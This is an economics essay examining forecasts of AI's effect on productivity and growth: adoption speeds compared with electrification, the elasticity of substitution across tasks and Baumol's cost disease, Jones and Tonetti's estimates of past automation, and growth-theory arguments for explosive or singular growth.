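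Suppose a firm has 100 workers who each make one unit of output a year, and statisticians count only the units sold. For two years, ten of the workers stop making units and reorganise the firm's work around a new technology. In the third year, all 100 return to production and make 1.05 units each.

| Year | Units sold | Reorganisation, valued at cost | Measured productivity growth | Growth with reorganisation counted as output |
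|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0 | | |
| 1 | 90 | 10 | −10% | 0% |
| 2 | 90 | 10 | 0% | 0% |
| 3 | 105 | 0 | 16.7% | 5% |

Measured productivity falls and then jumps, although the workers were equally productive throughout the first two years. Even the 5 percent overstates the rise in TFP, because the firm has built up 20 units' worth of know-how, which is a form of capital. If that capital earns 10 percent a year, it accounts for 2 of the 5 extra units, leaving about 3 percent as TFP.

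Brynjolfsson and his co-authors applied the method to computer hardware and software in the United States. With the missing investment included, total factor productivity at the end of 2017 was 15.9 percent higher than the official figure.

A forecaster who accepts this premise should expect official productivity to lag behind the true benefits of AI. But the premise also makes a forecast hard to refute, because weak productivity figures could reflect either a large hidden investment or a technology that does little. Distinguishing the two requires direct evidence that firms are reorganising, but the costs of fitting AI into a firm's systems are not directly observable, according to the Federal Reserve note *The AI Buildout and the Economy* (Soto, Thieu and Allen, 2026).

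### How the forecasts use this history

Goldman Sachs's 2023 report relies most openly on the history of electricity and computers. Its economists found that the productivity booms from the electric motor and the personal computer each began about 20 years after the technical breakthrough, when roughly half of US businesses had adopted the technology. Annual labour productivity growth was then around 1.5 percentage points higher for ten years. Their forecast assumes that AI will produce the same boom as soon as it is widely adopted, but gives no start date for the boom.

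Aghion and Bunel's comparison with past technologies, which gives 0.8 to 1.3 percentage points of extra productivity growth a year, also leaves out the delay before a technology raises growth. They take the gains from the decade when a past technology boomed and apply them to AI's first decade. Electricity added 1.3 points a year in the 1920s. If it had added nothing before then, its average contribution from 1882 to 1929 would have been under 0.3 points a year. The comparison is therefore a reasonable guide to how large an AI boom might be, but it gives no evidence that the boom will come in the next ten years.

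The OECD's 2024 forecast, by Filippucci and colleagues, instead sets the share of adopters after ten years at 23 percent in its slower scenario and 40 percent in its faster one. Both shares are within the range of earlier general-purpose technologies. Since the gain in the formula is proportional to adoption, moving from 23 to 40 percent multiplies it by about 1.7. The OECD's estimates of TFP growth differ by more, from 0.25 to 0.6 percentage points a year, because the faster scenario also assumes more capable AI. In both scenarios, sectors with slow productivity growth then lower the total.

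The Penn Wharton Budget Model forecasts that AI's contribution to growth will peak in 2032. Adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, which is steepest halfway up, so this peak implies that adoption will be roughly half complete ten years after ChatGPT's release. Electricity took much longer, reaching the halfway point 35 years after the first factory motor. Slow adoption therefore explains little of why Penn Wharton's forecast is small.

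### The same gain over 5, 10 and 30 years

The table shows how the borrowed adoption speed affects a forecast. It spreads Aghion and Bunel's task-based forecast of a 6.8 percent TFP gain evenly over three different periods. The last column adds up the extra output over 30 years, assuming annual output otherwise stays at today's level.

| Years until the full gain | Extra TFP growth a year | TFP gain after 10 years | Extra output over 30 years, in years of today's output |
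|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.3 points | 6.8% | 1.9 |
| 10 | 0.66 points | 6.8% | 1.7 |
| 30 | 0.22 points | 2.2% | 1.0 |

The annual growth rate changes by a factor of six, but the total benefit over 30 years changes by less than a factor of two. Someone who compares forecasts only by growth rates can therefore mistake a disagreement about timing for one about what AI can do. Reaching the full gain in five years instead of ten matters a great deal for a government's next budget but not much for people's income over a working life.

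The MIT Stone Center's online calculator also keeps the cumulative gain fixed when users change the horizon. This assumption is questionable for long periods, because AI would keep improving as it spread. If the saving on a task rose from 40 to 55 percent over 30 years, the cumulative gain would be 9.4 percent, or 0.3 percentage points a year. That is still less than half the annual rate for a ten-year horizon.

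### Will AI spread as slowly?

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, make the best-known case for slow adoption in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They expect AI's economic effects to take decades, because adoption is limited by how fast people, organisations and institutions can change, however quickly the models improve. They also distinguish how many people use AI from how much they use it. In surveys from 2024, about 40 percent of US adults had used generative AI, but it assisted with only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

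The argument from history has several premises, which hold for AI to different degrees. One is that users have to wait for a physical network. American factories needed power stations and transmission lines, whereas most office workers already have a computer and an internet connection. AI suppliers still have to build data centres, and Carollo and colleagues find that this has raised the prices of memory chips and other inputs. Higher input prices can make AI scarcer or more expensive for a time, but individual firms don't have to wait to be connected.

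Applying these adoption speeds to AI also assumes that AI will stay expensive for a long time. Electricity had been in factories for about 30 years before its price fell enough to speed up adoption, whereas the price of a given AI ability has been falling by a factor of about 13 each year. This drop doesn't lower the fixed cost of fitting AI into a firm's systems, which Soto and colleagues count separately.

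Old equipment also slowed the adoption of electricity, because a factory owner who switched early had to abandon a working plant. A firm that subscribes to an AI model can keep its computers, but it may have old software that no agent can operate and staff whose skills and job descriptions fit the old way of working. These are weaker obstacles than a steam-powered building, though they may last just as long in a firm whose managers see no urgent reason to change.

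The assumption that transfers best to AI is that firms have to reorganise. Giving each employee a chatbot resembles group drive in early electrified factories, since it adds a new tool to an unchanged sequence of work. Advocates of fast adoption reply that AI can help to install itself. According to AI Frontiers' summary of the debate, Goldman Sachs's side also hopes that AI will automate compliance work and speed up regulatory approval, which electricity could not do. AI probably shortens the technical part of reorganisation more than the managerial part, because an agent can already write much of the code that connects a firm's systems but can't decide which department loses its budget or who answers for a mistake.

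Regulation and liability matter most in a few industries. AI Frontiers uses the example of health care, which makes up about 10 percent of GDP in rich countries. A hospital that wants AI to read scans has to deal with medical device rules, insurers' payment codes and unclear liability if the software misses a tumour. The EU's AI Act classifies medical AI as high-risk and so adds requirements for it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect adoption in safety-critical work to trail far behind invention.

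How much this slows a forecast depends on how much of the AI-suitable work is in such industries. Suppose a fifth of Aghion and Bunel's gain comes from regulated work that takes 30 years to change, and the rest comes from work that takes ten. The TFP gain after ten years then falls from 6.8 to 5.9 percent. Regulation would have to cover far more of the economy, or also slow unregulated industries, to turn a ten-year transition into a 30-year one.

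None of these premises makes electricity's 35 years a good default for AI. The need to reorganise is the strongest reason to expect a delay, but in the 1920s the length of that delay depended partly on how long factory buildings lasted, and nothing comparable determines how quickly office work can be reorganised.

### How widely and how much people use AI

Estimates of how many have adopted AI vary widely across surveys. *Monitoring AI Adoption in the US Economy* (Allen, 2026) compares three of these surveys. The American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* reports further figures, for businesses in four countries, from the executive survey in *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026).

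| Measure | Share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| US firms that use AI in any business function (Census Bureau) | 18% | Dec 2025 |
| US workers whose firm uses AI (survey of executives) | 78% | Nov 2025 |
| US workers whose firm uses large language models (survey of executives) | 54% | Nov 2025 |
| US workers who use generative AI for work | 41% | Nov 2025 |
| US workers who used it daily in the past week | 12% | Nov 2025 |
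| Businesses in four countries that use AI | 69% | Nov 2025 to Jan 2026 |

Much of the gap between 18 and 78 percent arises because the first figure counts firms and the second counts workers. About 57 percent of US firms have fewer than five employees, while firms with 250 or more employ 56 percent of workers and use AI most. The wording of survey questions also affects the figures. Until November 2025, the Census Bureau asked only about AI in "producing goods or services", and the share of manufacturers reporting AI use rose by 159 percent when the Bureau broadened the question.

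This choice of measure determines when Goldman Sachs's ten years begin, because its economists expect a boom once about half of businesses have adopted AI. Adoption had reached that level by the end of 2025 according to the executives' answers, but was still well below it according to the Census Bureau's count.

Current growth rates give a rough idea of how far off widespread adoption is. If everyone eventually adopts, the share of adopters at time t in the S-curve that Fink and colleagues describe is 1/(1 + e^(−k(t − m))), where m is the date at which half have adopted and k is the speed of adoption. The share at two different dates is enough to calculate k, and going from 10 to 90 percent adoption then takes 4.39/k. The bottom three rows of the table start from the 10 percent diffusion implied by the mid-2026 figures of Korinek and colleagues, and show how fast AI would have to spread to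 reach each of their scenarios.

| What spreads | Two observations | Years from 10 to 90 percent |
|---|---|---|
| Electric power in US factories | 50% in 1919, 80% in 1929 | 32 |
| Daily use of generative AI at work | 9.1% in Nov 2024, 12% in Nov 2025 | 14 |
| Any use of generative AI at work | 31% in Nov 2024, 40.7% in Nov 2025 | 10 |
| US firms using AI, old Census question | 5.7% in Sept 2024, 9.6% in Sept 2025 | 8 |
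| Modest scenario | 10% in mid-2026, 20% in 2030 | 19 |
| Substantial scenario | 10% in mid-2026, 40% in 2030 | 9 |
| Extreme scenario | 10% in mid-2026, 60% in 2030 | 6 |

If firms kept adopting AI at the speed in the fourth row, half of them would use it by autumn 2028. At the speed of factory electrification, half would use it by late 2036. Even the modest scenario requires AI to spread considerably faster than electricity did, and the extreme scenario requires it to spread faster than any of the surveys show.

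One year of growth is weak evidence for an entire adoption curve, and Allen notes that adoption by firms had slowed in the second quarter of 2025. The rows also measure different things. The electricity row measures the share of power that came from electricity, so a factory that electrified one machine in ten adds little to it. The Census Bureau counts a firm that uses AI for one email the same as a firm that has rebuilt its accounts department around it. Daily use is the closest match in the table, although it doesn't measure the amount of work done each day. If daily use kept growing at its current speed, half of workers would use AI daily by about 2032.

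Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026), in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?*, asked a representative sample of US workers about their tasks and found that fewer than half use generative AI in most occupations and tasks. So people who do nearly the same work, with the same tools on the market, make different choices. Regulation and AI's abilities can't explain much of that difference, which probably depends more on managers, habits and training.

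*AI, Productivity, and Work* (Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues, 2026) also finds that AI use among US firms is wide but shallow. The executives surveyed report larger productivity gains than were measured. Most of the gains seem to come from new products and higher demand, and less from cost cutting. Forecasts that count only savings on existing tasks might therefore miss much of the gain, even if their adoption curves are accurate.

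### What shows up in productivity so far

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in nonfarm businesses was 2.1 percent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That growth rate is at the low end of its range over the past two years. In a Federal Reserve staff paper published the same month, Carollo and colleagues attribute the recent pickup in productivity mostly to factors that predate generative AI.

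Soto and colleagues looked for AI's effect on productivity by sorting industries into three groups according to their exposure to AI. Productivity has grown faster in highly exposed industries, such as information and finance, than in less exposed ones, such as construction. But the trends in all three groups have been fairly steady, so the gap between them may have nothing to do with AI. The researchers suggest watching whether the gap widens. Even then, a fall in prices caused by AI could distort the figures, because statisticians often infer the output of service firms from their revenue.

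AI already affects GDP through the spending needed to build it. Soto and colleagues estimate that spending on software, data centres and computing equipment contributed meaningfully to growth from 2025 to the first quarter of 2026, although imports of equipment offset much of that contribution in some quarters. This spending can raise growth substantially before anyone uses AI productively, so a forecaster who compares a predicted productivity gain with recent GDP growth risks mistaking the effect of the spending for the gain.

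At current levels of use, AI's effect on productivity should be far too small to see in quarterly data. By the mid-2026 figures of Korinek and colleagues, people did about 1.4 percent of the economy's work with AI, which cut the cost of that work by 26 to 36 percent. With a labour share of 60 percent, this gives a total gain in total factor productivity of 0.25 to 0.4 percent, or about 0.1 points a year over the three and a half years since ChatGPT's release. Most forecasts of large effects also place them later. The three scenarios of Korinek and colleagues diverge almost entirely after 2027, so productivity growth in 2026 is poor evidence for choosing between them.

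## The premise that slow tasks hold back the rest

Even if every firm that could use AI did so, people would still do some of the work. Many forecasters assume that this remaining work limits how rich the economy can get, however cheap everything else becomes. Coey (2026), in *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other*, attributes much of the gap between economists' and AI researchers' growth forecasts to this premise. Forecasting models usually represent the premise with one borrowed number, the elasticity of substitution across tasks (σ).

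### What σ measures

If one task becomes 1 percent cheaper relative to another, firms use about σ percent more of it relative to the other. At σ = 0.5, a 10 percent fall in price raises relative use by only about 5 percent, so firms spend a smaller share of their money on the cheaper task. At σ = 1 the share stays the same, and above 1 it rises.

Most forecasters use a formula in which σ is the same at every price and quantity:

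Y = (Σ aᵢ × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ))^(σ/(σ−1))

Here Y is total output, yᵢ is the amount of task i done, and aᵢ is the task's weight. The weights add up to 1. At σ = 1 the formula becomes a product, with each yᵢ raised to the power of its weight.

Suppose AI makes half of all tasks 100 times as productive, and every worker and machine stays on the same task as before. If σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, is 0.5, the exponent (σ−1)/σ is −1, so output is multiplied by 1/(0.5/100 + 0.5), or 1.98. Even an infinite gain on those tasks would only double output. At σ = 1 output is multiplied by 100^0.5, or 10, and at σ = 2 by (0.5 × 10 + 0.5)², or about 30. The tasks that hold back output when σ is below 1 are called weak links.

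These results depend heavily on the assumption that workers and machines stay in place. If they could switch tasks and be as productive as those already doing them, output would rise 3.3-fold at σ = 0.5, because they would move to the tasks that AI doesn't improve, and about 50-fold at σ = 2, because they would move to the tasks that it does. At σ = 1 output would still rise 10-fold, because nobody would have a reason to move.

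### Baumol's cost disease

In the 1960s the economist William Baumol described a slowdown that follows the same arithmetic. Suppose 100 workers can each make ten chairs or give ten haircuts a day, and people always want equal numbers of both. Fifty workers make 500 chairs and the other fifty give 500 haircuts. Then chair-making becomes ten times as productive, while haircutting stays the same. Hairdressers would leave for the chair factory unless their pay kept up, so a haircut comes to cost as much as ten chairs. About 9 workers now make chairs and 91 cut hair, and people get 909 of each. If chair-making becomes ten times as productive again, about 99 workers cut hair and people get 990 of each, a gain of only 9 percent.

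Baumol's cost disease comes from people's demand for separate products, such as chairs and haircuts. A chair factory can run without hairdressers. Weak links arise within production, when one product needs several steps. A builder who gets architectural drawings instantly still can't hand over a house until electricians have wired it.

Forecasters can use the same formula for buyers' choices among industries and for the steps of work within a firm, but the evidence for each is different. The shift in spending that Baqaee and Farhi measured shows how buyers divide their money among industries. It is weak evidence of whether a law firm can do without one of its steps. Korinek and colleagues use a single σ for both.

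### Where 0.5 comes from

The 0.5 that Korinek and colleagues took from a 2022 paper by Acemoglu and Restrepo originally comes from data on Danish factories. *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics* (Humlum, 2019) used customs records from 1995 to 2015 to find 454 cases in which a firm imported industrial robots, at an average cost of $311,000. Firms that adopted robots raised output by 20 percent and cut their wage bill for production workers, such as welders and assemblers, by 20 percent. Their total wage bill rose by 8 percent because they hired more technicians, engineers and researchers.

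Humlum then fitted a model in which a manufacturer combines broad groups of workers with materials and conventional equipment, all with the same σ. His σ describes how far a factory shifts between, say, welders and engineers when their relative pay changes. A low value is plausible there because welders can't easily replace engineers, but it is much less plausible for similar individual tasks, such as two contract reviews.

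*Past Automation and Future A.I.*, a working paper by the Stanford economists Jones and Tonetti (2026), also began with 0.5 in January for σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks, citing Acemoglu and Restrepo. By the end of March, they had switched to 0.3 and gave a different justification. If machines always did the same set of tasks, σ would equal the elasticity of substitution between capital and labour. But firms give machines more tasks when wages rise, which makes capital and labour easier to substitute. Estimates of capital-labour substitution are therefore an upper limit for σ.

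The estimates they cite are 0.3 from Sebastian Gechert and colleagues' 2022 review of many studies, 0.4 to 0.5 from Alwyn Young, and 0.5 to 0.7 from Ezra Oberfield and Devesh Raval. These support a σ below 1, but not 0.3 in particular, which is the lowest of them. In January, Jones and Tonetti had cited the same review for a typical estimate of about 0.5. Charles Jones also co-authored Korinek and colleagues' paper, which still used 0.5 in September. A July blog post, Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026), gives Jones and Tonetti's value as 0.2.

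Some estimates of the elasticity of substitution are above 1. Korinek and colleagues cite one, from a study of occupations by Ariel Burstein, Eduardo Morales and Jonathan Vogel (2019). Adachi finds that robots replace production and transport workers more easily than capital goods in general do. In his US data, a 10 percent fall in the cost of robots goes with a 1.2 percent fall in those workers' wages. Adachi's finding is a problem for Korinek and colleagues, whose σ also covers substitution between a machine and a person on the same kind of task. It is less of a problem for Jones and Tonetti, who treat the two as perfect substitutes within a task and apply σ only between tasks.

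Jones and Tonetti also point out that the share of US business output going to the owners of computers rose from about 3.7 to 4.3 percent in the late 1990s and has since fallen to 3.0 percent, even though a chip now holds 50 million times as many transistors as in the 1970s. If σ is below 1, the share should fall when something gets much cheaper. This evidence is more persuasive here than Humlum's estimate because it covers the whole economy and doesn't depend on how researchers group occupations. But it mostly reflects computers that followed fixed rules, and the data end before most of the recent spending on AI data centres.

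### When σ changes a forecast

Over a few years, σ makes little difference. The first two rows of the table show the TFP gains in Korinek and colleagues' scenarios for 2030, recalculated with other values of σ. In the last row, AI makes a third of the economy's work 100 times cheaper. All three rows assume that workers and capital can move between tasks.

| Change | σ = 0.3 | σ = 0.5 | σ = 1 | σ = 2 |
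|---|---|---|---|---|
| Substantial scenario: 12% of tasks, 36% cheaper | 2.8% | 3.0% | 3.3% | 4.1% |
| Extreme scenario: 30% of tasks, 55% cheaper | 12% | 13% | 15% | 22% |
| A third of all work, 100 times cheaper | 74% | 104% | 364% | 3,300% |

A forecaster who expects costs to fall by half can therefore use an inaccurate σ from another field without changing the productivity estimate much, but σ matters more than almost any other input for one who expects tasks to become almost free.

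σ has a larger effect on how income is divided. Suppose AI does 30 percent of the tasks on its own, as fast as in the extreme scenario, and no new tasks for people appear. By Korinek and colleagues' approximate formula, the labour share would fall by about 30 percent if nothing else changed. The tasks that people keep then become more expensive relative to the others. That gives back about 12 of the 30 points at σ = 0.5, 17 at σ = 0.3 and none at σ = 1. Weak links therefore slow growth but protect workers' share of income.

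### What automation has added since 1950

Jones and Tonetti are unusual in testing the premise against history. They split TFP growth into two parts:

TFP growth = growth from people and all other sources + capital share × (machines' improvement rate − people's improvement rate)

The improvement rates are how fast machines and people get better at the tasks they already do. When a machine takes over a task, the switch brings no gain, because a firm switches when the machine and the person cost the same. The gain comes afterwards, as the machine keeps improving and a person would not have improved.

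They can't observe these rates directly, so they work backwards from the speed of automation. They estimate that 1.7 percent of people's remaining tasks passed to machines each year in US private business from 1950 to 2023. They also assume that machines tend to take over tasks with above-average labour costs first. They base this on Moravec's paradox, the observation that what is hard for people, such as long calculations, is often easy for machines, and vice versa. With σ at 0.3, this implies that people and all other sources contributed at most −0.1 percent a year, and that machines improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than people did.

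The next calculation assumes that machines kept improving after 1950 but never took over any task that people still did that year. With σ below 1, the machines' tasks would have taken a shrinking share of spending as they became cheaper, and capital's share of income in 2023 would have been close to zero instead of 42 percent. Further improvements in machines would then have added very little, and 1.0 of the 1.2 percentage points of annual TFP growth would have been lost (87 percent, calculated from unrounded figures). If automation had stopped in 1987, the share of TFP growth lost would have been 57 percent in car manufacturing, 50 percent in retail and in software, and 20 percent in computer manufacturing.

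Jones and Tonetti's main estimate of how much past growth came from automation has changed. The January version of their paper, with σ at 0.5, found that essentially all TFP growth would have disappeared without automation. Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026), which summarizes a talk they gave in February, says that around half of past growth came from automation. Jones and Tonetti also say that automation's contribution is zero if one counts only the moment of switching.

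### The chatbot's estimates

The 1.7 percent figure is based on estimates by ChatGPT. Jones and Tonetti considered hiring assistants to review the literature, but instead asked the chatbot's research tool to list tasks that each industry has needed since 1950 and that people could in principle do. They then asked it what fraction of each task machines did in each decade, and averaged the answers with equal weights. For private business, the average share done by machines rises from 33 percent in 1950 to 81 percent in 2023. The published instructions for the car industry include a request to consider "the fraction of farms that have automated the task", apparently left over from the version for agriculture.

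The January paper describes its use of ChatGPT as its own "weak link", and the March version includes a plan for repeated runs to measure the error. The results depend heavily on these estimates. If the true automation rate was half the estimated rate, people and other sources could account for up to 1.1 of the 1.2 points of annual TFP growth, and machines would need to have improved only 0.1 points a year faster than people. The finding that most growth came from automation would then have almost no support.

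The estimates also fit badly with σ = 0.5. By this calculation, freezing automation at that value would remove 134 percent of TFP growth, which is possible only if people and all other sources together got worse by at least 0.9 percent a year, or nearly half over 73 years. It is hard to believe that office workers and mechanics became that much worse at the tasks they kept, or that anything else offset their progress on that scale. At σ = 0.1, freezing automation would remove 57 percent of TFP growth. Either σ is well below 0.5 or machines took over fewer tasks than ChatGPT estimated.

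### Simulated futures

Jones and Tonetti then project the economy forward, with automation producing more ideas, which in turn produce more automation. In the January version, output is 4 percent higher by 2040, and 19 percent higher by 2060, than it would be if growth stayed constant. The March version lowers the 2060 figure to 13 percent. Jones's slides for a May talk, *A.I. and Our Economic Future* (2026), give a figure of about 15 percent.

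They simulate three possibilities for the final tasks: machines eventually do everything, people always keep 3 percent of tasks, or people's share shrinks towards zero without ever reaching it. In the very long run, the first leads to explosive growth, the second to growth of 0.5 percent a year, and the third to something in between. But all three paths look nearly the same for the next 75 years. If automation continues at its historical pace, whether machines will ever do the last few tasks therefore matters little for a forecast for 2040 or 2060.

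The assumed pace of automation matters more. In another simulation, machines throughout the economy improve as fast as they have in the computer industry. Growth passes 6 percent a year by 2030 and approaches 10 percent by 2040, and income becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some essential tasks. Both simulations set σ at 0.3, so the 13 percent result depends on the assumption that AI will automate work no faster than earlier machines did, as well as on weak links.

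### If machines can do the remaining tasks

Bayesian Investor accepts most of the model but expects growth of at least 30 percent a year by 2040. The post argues that σ stops mattering once the weak links are no longer human labour, and predicts that by around 2030 robots will be able to do general physical work as well as a typical person. It also points out that Jones and Tonetti's data end between 2017 and 2023, too early to show much effect from systems that can apply what they learn on one task to others.

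This objection is right that a lasting weak link has to be something people can't quickly make more of. Human labour fits that description, but firms can build more machines for whatever task is slowest. The machine that improves most slowly can still hold back the rest, though, and Bayesian Investor expects energy and similar limits to constrain growth after 2030. σ would still affect how tightly those limits constrained it. The disagreement is therefore mostly about robots, and the post's evidence for 2030 is largely AI's progress on cognitive work and a few research results on robot dexterity.

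Jones had already used self-driving cars in his May slides to show how long the last steps can take. They are still spreading more than 20 years after a 2005 robot car race organised by the US defence research agency DARPA. Jones also notes that a computer can invert a matrix almost instantly but that people still have to decide which matrix to invert. He argues that growth speeds up only after the vast majority of weak links have gone.

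Moll and Imas also defend forecasts of slower growth, although they think an explosion in AI capabilities is already under way. They argue that double-digit growth requires several conditions at once, including that people keep spending heavily on what gets automated. That condition fails if buyers shift their spending to messy jobs that no machine does completely, to services that people want from other people, or to scarce materials. Better AI could automate the messy jobs fully, but it would do less about the other two.

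### If firms redesign the work

Another objection is that σ rises when firms have time to reorganise. Within a year, a bank with cheap software still needs staff at its counters. Over ten years it can move customers to an app and close branches, so counter work no longer holds back the rest of the bank, even though it was never automated. Humlum's data cover firms that had already bought robots for particular jobs, and may miss much of this longer adjustment.

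Jones and Tonetti's framework contains a partial answer. They treat a new way of doing an old task as an improvement in how machines or people perform it, as when tractors changed ploughing. A redesign therefore appears as faster progress or more automation, and σ stays the same. The 2 percent growth rate and the falling income share of computers already reflect a century of such redesigns, including the bank app. It is still uncertain whether AI makes redesign easier than earlier machines did, and estimates of σ from past data cannot settle that.

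Jones and Tonetti calculate what would happen if machines with infinite productivity did half of labour's work, with that half making up a third of GDP. The result depends on σ, the elasticity of substitution between tasks. Output would rise by nearly a fifth at σ = 0.3 and by half at σ = 0.5, and it would more than triple at σ = 0.75. A modest rise in σ through reorganisation would therefore change a long-run forecast more than any plausible change in the exposure scores.

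### If the remaining share shrinks

If tasks that make up a share s of spending become free, Jones and Tonetti's formula gives output as (1/(1−s))^(σ/(1−σ)) times its old level. They keep workers and machines in their original tasks, so the people whose work AI now does contribute nothing elsewhere. If those people and machines could move to the remaining tasks and do them equally well, output would be higher by a further factor of 1/(1−s), which grows as AI takes over more of the economy.

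| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, everyone can move | σ = 0.5, nobody moves | σ = 0.5, everyone can move |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% (software) | 1.01 | 1.03 | 1.02 | 1.04 |
| 33% (half of labour's work) | 1.19 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 2.3 |
| 80% | 2.0 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| 95% | 3.6 | 72 | 20 | 400 |

The figures are multiples of today's output. Whether people can move matters at least as much as σ does, and it matters more as the free share grows. The actual multiple for a given year lies between the columns, since some accountants could become electricians, but few could do so quickly. The well-known small numbers for infinite automation come from the case in which nobody moves, so they suit a forecast for the next few years better than one for 2050.

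### Care work, drug trials and software

Jones and Tonetti give helping an elderly patient with dementia through a confused night as one example of work that people will probably do for decades. Bayesian Investor concedes that something may prevent the automation of such care, but replies that economic expansion doesn't depend on it. This is a good reply to the weak-links argument, because a chip factory can run whether or not a care home has enough staff. But it doesn't answer Baumol's cost disease, because GDP counts care at what people pay for it. If everything else becomes cheap and families spend a growing share of their income on carers, measured growth will slow towards the rate at which care improves, even if factory output keeps growing quickly.

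Drug trials are closer to a true weak link, because researchers have to wait to see whether patients get better and whether side effects appear. Suppose a drug takes four years to discover and six to test. If AI makes discovery 100 times faster, the total falls from ten years to just over six, and even instant discovery can't bring it below six. But the number of new drugs also depends on how many trials fail. If AI picks better candidates and the share of trials that succeed doubles, the same hospitals and patients produce twice as many approved drugs, even if no trial runs faster. The formula with a fixed σ leaves out this kind of gain, because it has no way for better work on one task to make another task more productive. Forecasters who use trials as proof that medicine can't speed up may therefore underestimate how many drugs will be approved, even though they are right about the time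 each one takes.

Software makes up about 2 percent of US GDP, so by the same formula, infinitely productive software would make the country only 2 percent richer at σ = 0.5 and 0.9 percent richer at σ = 0.3. The calculation measures the value of doing today's software tasks for free. It leaves out programmers in banks, hospitals and other firms outside the software industry, though counting them would raise the share by only a few points.

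The software calculation's larger omission is that firms use software to take over other tasks. If a small wholesaler can get a custom program for the price of a lunch, the main gain comes from the invoicing and stock-keeping that its staff no longer do, which fall outside the 2 percent. Jones and Tonetti include this effect only in their simulations of the future. Writing code is also only part of making software. Once AI does most of the coding, as it already does at Spotify, developers spend their time reviewing code, and review becomes the weak link.

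## Growth theory and the case for explosive growth

Weak links hold back growth only while some tasks stay slow. Many people who work on AI expect machines to take over those tasks too, and forecast growth at several times today's rate. Moll and Imas collect examples of these forecasts. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has said AI could raise annual growth to 10–15 percent, and Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Situational Awareness* allows for annual growth of 30 percent or more within a decade.

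The models behind forecasts of explosive growth come from textbook growth theory. Moll and Imas reject the forecasts, but they point out that nothing in standard theory keeps growth in single digits. In the theory, growth can become very fast if capital replaces labour, so that adding machines always remains worthwhile, or if AI does research, so that ideas arrive faster.

### Capital that replaces labour

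In Robert Solow's 1956 growth model, people invest part of what they produce in machines. With a fixed number of workers, each extra machine adds less output than the one before. If capital earns 40 percent of income, doubling the stock of machines multiplies output by 2^0.4, a 32 percent increase. Twice as many machines also wear out each year, so replacing them takes a growing share of investment, until growth from this source stops.

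If machines can do all the work, twice as many machines make twice as much output. The economy then grows at this rate:

growth = share of output invested × output per unit of capital − depreciation

Nothing on the right-hand side shrinks as machines accumulate, so growth can continue without new ideas or workers, but it need not be fast. In Korinek and colleagues' economy without AI, capital is worth 3.5 years of GDP, 5 percent of it wears out each year, and GDP grows by 2 percent a year, so firms must invest 24.5 percent of GDP. If machines took over all work but each dollar of capital produced only as much as it does today, growth would stay at 2 percent. The table gives the growth rate of a fully automated economy under other assumptions.

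| Yearly output per dollar of capital | 24.5% of output invested | 50% of output invested |
|---|---|---|
| $0.29 (today) | 2% | 9% |
| $0.50 | 7% | 20% |
| $1.00 | 20% | 45% |
| $1.50 | 32% | 70% |

Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, argues that standard data on US industry imply a fully automated economy could double its output roughly every year. That requires continuous growth of 70 percent a year, which in the table takes capital about five times as productive as today's and reinvestment of half of all output. Neither assumption is absurd. Much of today's capital consists of houses and roads, and a machine that one shift of workers runs for 40 hours a week could run for up to 168. But both are assumptions about machines nobody has built yet, and the growth rate depends on them at least as much as on automation.

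### Ideas that get harder to find

The other route starts from an equation that Charles Jones published in 1995:

dA/dt = ν × R^λ × A^φ

The growth rate of ideas is ν × R^λ / A^(1−φ), where A is the stock of ideas, which determines total factor productivity (TFP), R is research effort, and ν is a constant. The exponent λ is below 1 if researchers duplicate one another's work. If φ is below 1, each proportional gain gets harder as ideas accumulate, so a constant number of researchers produces ever slower growth, and steady growth needs ever more research effort. Economists call this case semi-endogenous growth.

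Korinek and colleagues take the value of 1 − φ from a 2020 study by Nicholas Bloom and colleagues, who estimated it at 3.1 for the whole economy, with λ set to 1. Research effort must then grow by 3.1 percent a year to keep TFP growing by 1 percent a year. A permanent doubling of research effort eventually multiplies TFP by 2^(1/3.1), a gain of about 25 percent. This is a level effect, and if TFP would otherwise grow by 1 percent a year, about half of the gain arrives in the first 20 years.

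| Research effort multiplied by | TFP after 10 years | TFP after 30 years | TFP in the long run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.08 | 1.16 | 1.25 |
| 10 | 1.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 2.9 | 3.8 | 4.4 |
| 1,000 | 6.1 | 7.9 | 9.3 |

The figures are multiples of what TFP would have been anyway. The same equation produces both the 25 percent gain, which economists often cite as a reason to expect little from faster research, and the bottom row. A sixfold rise in ten years is about 20 percent a year, which counts as explosive growth even though it eventually fades. Copies of an AI system might multiply a thousandfold in a few years, which human researchers could never do.

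The ten-year column also depends on λ itself, but the data identify only the ratio of 1 − φ to λ, which is 3.1. If λ were 0.5, the long-run column would stay the same, but a thousandfold increase in effort would raise TFP only threefold in ten years.

### When better AI does more research

Explosive growth in the strict sense requires a feedback loop in which ideas increase the research effort that goes into finding more ideas. If AI does all the research on AI software and the number of chips stays fixed, doubling the efficiency of the software (A) doubles the research effort (R).

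With a coefficient of 3.1, ideas still get harder to find faster than the researchers improve. Each doubling of A takes more than four times as long as the last, and progress slows toward zero. With a coefficient of 0.5, each doubling takes 71 percent as long as the last. If the first took a year, infinitely many would follow within three and a half years. Economists call this a singularity. No real economy could reach infinity, so the result means only that growth speeds up until something outside the equation stops it.

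The dividing line is a coefficient of 1. The 3.1 figure is an average for the whole economy and doesn't measure software specifically. In *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, Eth and Davidson (2025) ask which side of the line software research falls on. They also consider whether researchers need ever more computing power to discover better algorithms, and whether the time needed to train each new system would slow the loop.

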